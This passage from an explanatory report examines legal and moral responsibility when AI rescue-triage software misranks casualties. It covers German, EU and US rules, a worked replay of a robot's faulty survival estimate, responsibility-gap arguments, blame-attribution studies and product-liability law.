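The 2021 ruling still stands, so Germany has a constitutional duty to protect disabled patients, but no national statute does so. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners called for uniform state rules two days after the court published its order. In an answer published by the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament, the Berlin government said the states were still discussing whether and how to act together. If they don't act together, a developer could face up to sixteen different rules, and two patients in equal need could get different priority on either side of a state border.

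### What US law demands

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. Legal requirements there depend mainly on whether the software is a medical device, who uses it and in which state.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment. A 2016 law exempts some tools that advise health professionals, provided the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The exemption does not cover tools that analyse medical images or signals, so a robot that diagnoses casualties from video and pulse signals would probably need to meet the FDA's rules. A tool that sorts a nurse's typed notes has a better case for exemption if it shows its reasons and leaves time to read them. The FDA already regulates one kind of medical prioritisation, since it has had a category since 2018 for software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's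 reading list.

No federal agency approves emergency dispatch software as such. States and local services set most of the rules. Illinois, for example, requires emergency medical dispatchers to use a priority system approved by both the state and the local medical director. This makes a named doctor responsible for the protocol, whether or not it uses AI.

Other federal rules address parts of the problem:

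| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (1986) | Hospitals in the Medicare programme must screen everyone who comes to their emergency department and stabilise emergencies | The order in which they see patients |
| Health department's anti-discrimination rule (2024) | Federally funded health providers must make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by decision tools | Which decision rule to use, and whether to publish it |
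| White House memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Federal agencies must test high-impact AI, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight and appeals | State, city and private services |

Unlike the AI Act, the anti-discrimination rule also covers tools without AI, such as a paper flowchart. The White House memorandum comes closest to the EU's list of duties, but it applies to veterans' hospitals and not to city fire departments.

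Some states add their own duties. In Texas, where DARPA held its final, a law in force since January 2026 requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. In an emergency, providers may do so as soon as reasonably possible, which is practical when patients cannot read a notice. But patients learn only that the provider used AI, and the law does not entitle anyone to the reasons for a ranking.

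None of these rules gives every American a right to see a decision log, have a person review a ranking or learn how the software weighs a missed casualty against a false alarm. A US rescue authority that wants a developer to provide these records and controls will usually have to require them in the purchase contract.

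## Who answers for a harmful choice, and how is it investigated?

Suppose instead that in the flood the robot collects C first, then A, then B, and B dies. The rescue authority had published "most expected survivors" as its rule, and under that rule the robot should have gone to B first. B's family asks who is to blame.

A death does not by itself show that anyone did wrong. C, for example, would probably die under any rule the authority chose. Other deaths result from a rule the authority can defend, such as if C would have lived had the robot not gone to B first.

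A choice is wrongful if someone failed in their duty. The authority may have adopted a rule it had no right to adopt, the developer may have supplied estimates that reasonable testing would have shown to be wrong, or the operator may have changed the order as a favour. An operator who abuses the power to override by sending the robot to a cousin first has made a wrongful choice even if every casualty survives.

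### Replaying the decision

The authority should copy the decision log and keep the exact version of the software before anyone updates or restarts the robot. The copy should include the raw sensor recordings, the settings, the radio messages and what the operator's screen showed.

The investigator first runs the logged data through the same software without changing anything. This should produce C, A, B again. If it doesn't, the log is incomplete or the software has a random element, and the investigator has to resolve that before drawing conclusions from any other test.

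In this flood, the log shows that the software misjudged B:

| B's chance of survival | Collected at 10 minutes | Collected at 20 minutes | Collected at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's estimate | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Accurate figure | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

On the software's figures, C, A, B was the best order, with 0.30 + 0.85 + 0.62 = 1.77 expected survivors. On the accurate figures it gives only 1.25, compared with 1.70 for B, C, A. The investigator then changes one element at a time and leaves the rest as the robot had it:

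| Change | Order | B's actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | C, A, B | 0.10 |
| Correct the estimate for B | B, C, A | 0.70 |
| Use "sickest first" instead | C, B, A | 0.40 |
| Use "first found, first served" instead | A, B, C | 0.40 |

Correcting the estimate restores the order that the published rule should have produced, so the error was in the estimate rather than the rule. Either of the other rules would also have helped B, but that is not evidence against "most expected survivors", which gives B a better chance than either of them when its inputs are right. An investigator who asked only what could have saved B might wrongly recommend a new rule and leave the faulty estimate in place.

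The result also depends on what the investigator counts as one element. If the investigator corrects only the 20-minute figure, the order stays C, A, B. Correcting only the 30-minute figure produces C, B, A. Neither change sends the robot to B first, so someone who tested the numbers separately might conclude that the estimates were not the main problem. But the two errors had the same cause. Suppose the software had recorded B as standing on a wall, when B was up to the chest in cold water. Correcting that fact changes both figures and restores B, C, A.

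To establish the accurate figures, the investigator needs evidence beyond B's death, such as camera footage and the water temperature. Even if the survival estimate of 0.62 had been right, B would have had a 38% chance of dying. If the software makes an error like this in one case out of ten, learning that B died raises the probability of such an error from 10% to only about 21%.

The replay should also cover the operator. A well-designed system flags near ties when the choice greatly affects someone's chance of survival. Here, the order C, A, B beat C, B, A by only 0.02 expected survivors, but the software estimated that the choice changed B's chance by just 0.03, so it would not have raised a flag. The faulty estimate caused the wrong order and also prevented the flag that would have given the operator a reason to check it.

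### Recorders, investigators and incident reports

Alan Winfield led the tests of the robot that wavered between two people and saved neither. In 2017, he and Marina Jirotka proposed a standard recorder for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*. Like an aircraft's flight data recorder, it would continuously store what the robot sensed and relevant data about its internal state. They argued that investigators would need this record to find out why a robot caused an accident.

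A recorder on the robot would not be enough to investigate a triage decision. B's death may have depended on what the operator saw, which the base station has to record, and on a radio call that never reached the robot. The recorder also has to survive the flood. Investigators still need a working copy of the software to replay the decision, because a recording of a complex model's internal state may be unintelligible.

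Aviation has long used accident investigators who are independent of the airline and the manufacturer. Under Annex 13 to the international civil aviation convention, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes from investigators who aren't trying to punish them.

A safety investigation can identify failures that a criminal case does not address. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The board named the driver's distraction by a phone as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's safety culture, its supervision of drivers and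 its failure to guard against their complacency. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

B's family may find an investigation that assigns no blame unsatisfying, and American law bars the use of the NTSB's reports in civil claims for damages. A fair compromise would give the family and the courts the log and the replay, but keep the operator's voluntary statements to investigators confidential. That would give them the facts of the rescue without discouraging the operator from being frank.

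Investigators can only examine deaths they hear about. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including malfunctions that lead "directly or indirectly" to serious harm (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The law firm Jones Walker puts the deadlines at two to fifteen days, depending on the incident's type and severity. The limit for a death is ten days. The European Commission announced draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 (*AI Act*, 2025).

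This duty was due to start in August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) does not include it in the sections of the Act it lists as postponed. But those sections define which systems are high-risk, so the duty will probably have little effect on triage before December 2027.

Ranking errors will be easy to miss even then. A robot that crushes someone has obviously malfunctioned, whereas B's death looks like an ordinary drowning. The developer, which has to report such errors, may never learn that the order was wrong unless the rescue authority replays the log. The authority should therefore replay the log of every rescue in which someone died waiting, and report the case if later evidence changes the order.

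The authority should also replay some rescues in which everyone lived. If B's actual chance of survival is 0.10, B would survive the same error in about 10 of 100 floods. Those near misses contain the same information about the software as a fatal case, so the authority can find the error without waiting for someone to die.

### When nobody seems responsible

The replay shows that the estimate "B is standing on a wall" was wrong, but no person wrote it. A model trained on thousands of images produced it from a new one. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create cases in which no one is fairly responsible. People are normally responsible for what they can foresee and control, but neither the developer who trains a machine nor its operator can predict everything it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using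 such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), and considered three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose a wrong target.
- The commander has less control over the choice the more autonomous the weapon is.
- The machine cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can really punish it.

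Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, and concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. That conclusion does not apply as easily to rescue, because a fire service that doesn't use a helpful robot may lose more people, while an army that doesn't use autonomous weapons may kill fewer.

If responsibility requires only that someone could have foreseen the kind of error, most of the gap in responsibility disappears. It was predictable that the software would sometimes misread people who are partly under water, even though nobody could have predicted that it would misread B on that day. A test in a swimming pool would have shown how often such errors happen. We already apply this standard to owners of dangerous dogs, who can be held responsible for a bite without having known whom the dog would bite.

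In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke replies to Sparrow that responsibility can be shared along the chain of command, since people at several levels decide how and where a machine may act. This is convincing for rescue too, but a well-known weakness of sharing responsibility is that each person may feel the matter belongs to someone else.

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens avoid that weakness by suggesting that a person of sufficient rank could accept responsibility for a machine in advance. A fire chief could sign for the robot before it enters service. Signing would not make the chief guilty of an error that nobody could have found, and it would be unjust to punish the chief for one. But B's family would have someone who must explain the decision, and the chief would have a strong reason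 to read the test results before signing.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) argues that there may be nobody to blame for a harm, nobody to explain a decision to those it affects, nobody to answer to the public, or nobody to prevent the harm. A good log and a named official can largely solve the last three problems. There may still be nobody to blame, for example if careful tests in water had found no fault. In that case, an honest explanation and compensation serve the family better than a search for a culprit.

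### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, the wrong person may get too much of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility can fall on a human who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system at the expense of its nearest operator.

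Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed "human error". The presidential commission found systemic problems, including a poor safety mindset, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

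Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse. But someone else had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident. A rescue operator with 44 seconds per casualty is in a similar position. If the screen shows 0.62 and no warning, the fact that the operator could have overridden the system has almost no bearing on who is responsible.

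Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people divide blame between human and machine drivers. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and each could be a human or a machine. Participants rated blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. When only one driver made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine.

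When a human and a machine shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. In the first experiment, with 786 participants, the difference was about 17 points. People also blamed the machine less when the other driver was human. For the same bad driving, a machine got 68 points of blame if the second driver was also a machine, but 57 if a human had failed to correct it.

The difference varied a lot between experiments. It was again about 17 points in the second and about 11 in the fourth, where participants read realistic newspaper articles. When the team repeated the fourth with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the difference fell to 2.6. The direction held in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups, but a gap of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale is unlikely to decide a court case. There is therefore fairly consistent evidence that human operators shield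 machines from blame, but only weak evidence that the effect is large.

Peng Liu and Yong Du, in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), compared crashes caused by the human with equivalent crashes caused by the automation. People judged the automation and its creators more harshly. This is consistent with the earlier result, which concerned crashes where both had erred, but it means that the public won't always blame the machine less. All these participants judged invented car crashes, and Awad and Levine leave open whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

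The first experiment's regression results also imply that a human second driver would get about 85 points of blame for wrongly intervening and about 76 for failing to correct the machine's mistake. An operator who expected similar treatment would have a reason to leave the list unchanged in doubtful cases. A rescue authority that wants operators to use good information therefore has to protect those who act on it reasonably and turn out to be wrong.

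### Stanford's vaccine list

Leaders can also shift blame onto a formula. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California had to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. Wamsley reports in *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* that the list included only seven of more than 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who often treated Covid patients. It did include some senior doctors who had worked from home since March.

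Talking Points Memo's *Only seven of Stanford’s first 5,000 vaccines were designated for medical residents* reports that residents were told they had lost out because they were young and had no assigned "location" to enter in the calculation. Stanford's leaders pointed to an error in the algorithm. But its behaviour was foreseeable, since it was not a machine-learning system. PBS's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford’s vaccine distribution algorithm* explains that it followed rules people had written, and the reporter Karen Hao told the radio programme Marketplace that it was not very complex.

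Anyone who had counted the residents on the list before approving it would have seen the problem, so Matthias's gap does not arise here. The chief residents made a more serious accusation in a letter to the leadership. As they understood it, someone had identified the error on Tuesday, and Stanford had decided not to revise the list before releasing it later that week. The formula explains the first draft of the list, but if they were right, people chose to keep it after the error was found. Stanford apologised and quickly revised its plan.

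A rescue authority could make the same excuse after B's death by saying that "the algorithm ranked B last". The authority should name who approved the rule, who tested the estimates and who knew about any errors.

### What each party answers for

A useful division of duties follows control. Each party should answer for what it could have known and changed:

| Party | Duties | At fault for B's death if |
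|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the estimates, disclose their limits, report uncertainty honestly, build the log | It knew, or proper tests would have shown, that the software misread people in water |
| Rescue authority | Choose and publish the rule, check that the system suits local conditions, train and staff the operators, keep the log | It sent the robot into a flood although the developer had tested it only on dry land |
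| Operator | Use the available information and time, override only for permitted reasons | The picture clearly showed B in the water, there was time to act, and the operator ignored it |

More than one of these can be true. If the developer warned against using the robot in floods and the authority deployed it anyway, the authority is mostly to blame. If the developer hid a bad test result, the authority could hardly have known about it.

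In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the safety researcher James Reason describes a fair way to judge the operator. In the "substitution test", the investigator asks whether other people with the same training would have acted differently in the same situation. The authority could show ten other operators the recorded screen at its original speed, with the other 33 casualties still on it. If nine of them also let the robot leave B until last, disciplining the one on duty would not make the next flood safer. The test can excuse an operator for a bad habit that everyone shares, and the authority then has to answer for that habit.

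### Who pays

Legal liability can exist without moral blame. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation without proving that its manufacturer was careless. It expressly covers software and applies to products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products, so the two regimes are likely to operate side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

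B's family would have to show that the robot was defective, that B suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", courts must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. A rescue robot arguably has such a purpose. That should not make the robot defective whenever someone dies, since no robot could have reliably saved all three people. The provision fits much better if the robot mistook a person in water for a person on a wall.

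Several rules help a family that doesn't understand the software:

- If the family presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require a form that is easy to understand.
- If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
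- If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the family need only show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The developer can rebut each presumption. It also has a defence if the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. Matthias's gap remains in law for such defects, but the defence would not cover a fault that a test in a swimming pool could reveal.

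The directive also offers some protection against the moral crumple zone. The developer owes the family the full amount even if a third party's act or omission contributed to the harm, so it can't reduce the compensation by arguing that the operator should have noticed the error. It may still try to recover money from the rescue authority afterwards under national law.

Families may struggle to get evidence. A family generally has three years to sue after it learns of the harm, the defect and who is liable, but the AI Act requires logs to be kept for only six months. The duty to disclose covers evidence the defendant has, so it is unclear what happens if the log has been lawfully deleted. The rescue authority may also hold the log without being a defendant. Authorities should keep the logs of fatal rescues until the deadline for claims has passed.

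B's family would find it relatively easy to prove causation. B dies in 90 of 100 floods when the robot comes third and in 30 when it comes first. If earlier help never does harm, the error caused 60 of those 90 deaths, or two thirds, which meets a standard of "more likely than not".

A smaller error can fall short of that standard. If a rule required the robot to go to C first, but it went to C second and C died, there would be only a one-in-eight chance that the error caused the death. A court applying that standard would award nothing. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), Britain's highest court rejected the claim of a patient whose delayed diagnosis had cut the chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. French courts can award compensation for the lost chance itself. That approach suits triage better, because a system that slightly reduces many people's chances of survival could otherwise cause several deaths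 without anyone receiving compensation.

The directive covers developers and suppliers, but not a rescue authority that only uses the robot. An authority can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the robot outside the developer's control and puts it into service commercially, but a public fire service may not be acting commercially. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which would have helped people sue users of AI as well. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. The Commission withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it judged that governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

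Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets out how companies must prevent harm, and B's family needs to know who pays after prevention has failed.

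Italy has filled part of the gap with its own decree, in force since 30 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. Italian courts can order a party or a third party to disclose system logs, although a third party who refuses risks a penalty of only €1,500 to €10,000. If harm results from a breach of the AI Act, courts presume the causal link. Claimants can also sue the responsible party's insurer directly. The decree makes it a crime for a professional user of a high-risk system to intentionally omit the required human oversight when this endangers life.

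Great Britain is outside the new directive. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* summarises proposals that the Law Commission, the official law reform body, published in October 2026. Where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, a defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or try to disprove it. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, according to the Law Commission's *Product liability*.

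Claims against public rescuers depend on national law and sometimes on which service sent the robot. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), an English court held an ambulance service liable for a long, unexplained delay after it had accepted a call, but suggested that a case about how the service had allocated scarce ambulances might be different. English fire services generally owe no duty to answer a call, though they can be liable for making matters worse. B's family might therefore have a claim against an ambulance service but none against a fire service that used the same robot. In Germany, the state normally pays for an official's negligence and can recover the money from the official only for intent or gross negligence, so the family can be compensated without bankrupting an operator who made an ordinary mistake under time pressure.

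A compensation scheme that does not require fault would spare families most of this litigation. New Zealand compensates people injured by medical treatment whether or not anyone was at fault, but its scheme excludes injuries due solely to a decision about allocating resources. A patient who lost a bed under a correctly applied rule would probably get nothing under the treatment provisions, while one whom a faulty score had ranked too low would have a better case. This distinction is easy to defend in principle, but somebody has to replay the decision to know which case applies.

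The EU directive allows national schemes, preferably not publicly funded, to compensate people when no liable party exists or can pay. For rescue robots, a levy on each machine could finance a fund that pays before it investigates. If the replay shows a defect, the fund could recover its costs from the developer, as state health bodies in Denmark, Iceland and France do when they pursue manufacturers after paying claims. B's family would not have to wait for that dispute to end, and the developer would still have a financial reason to fix the software.
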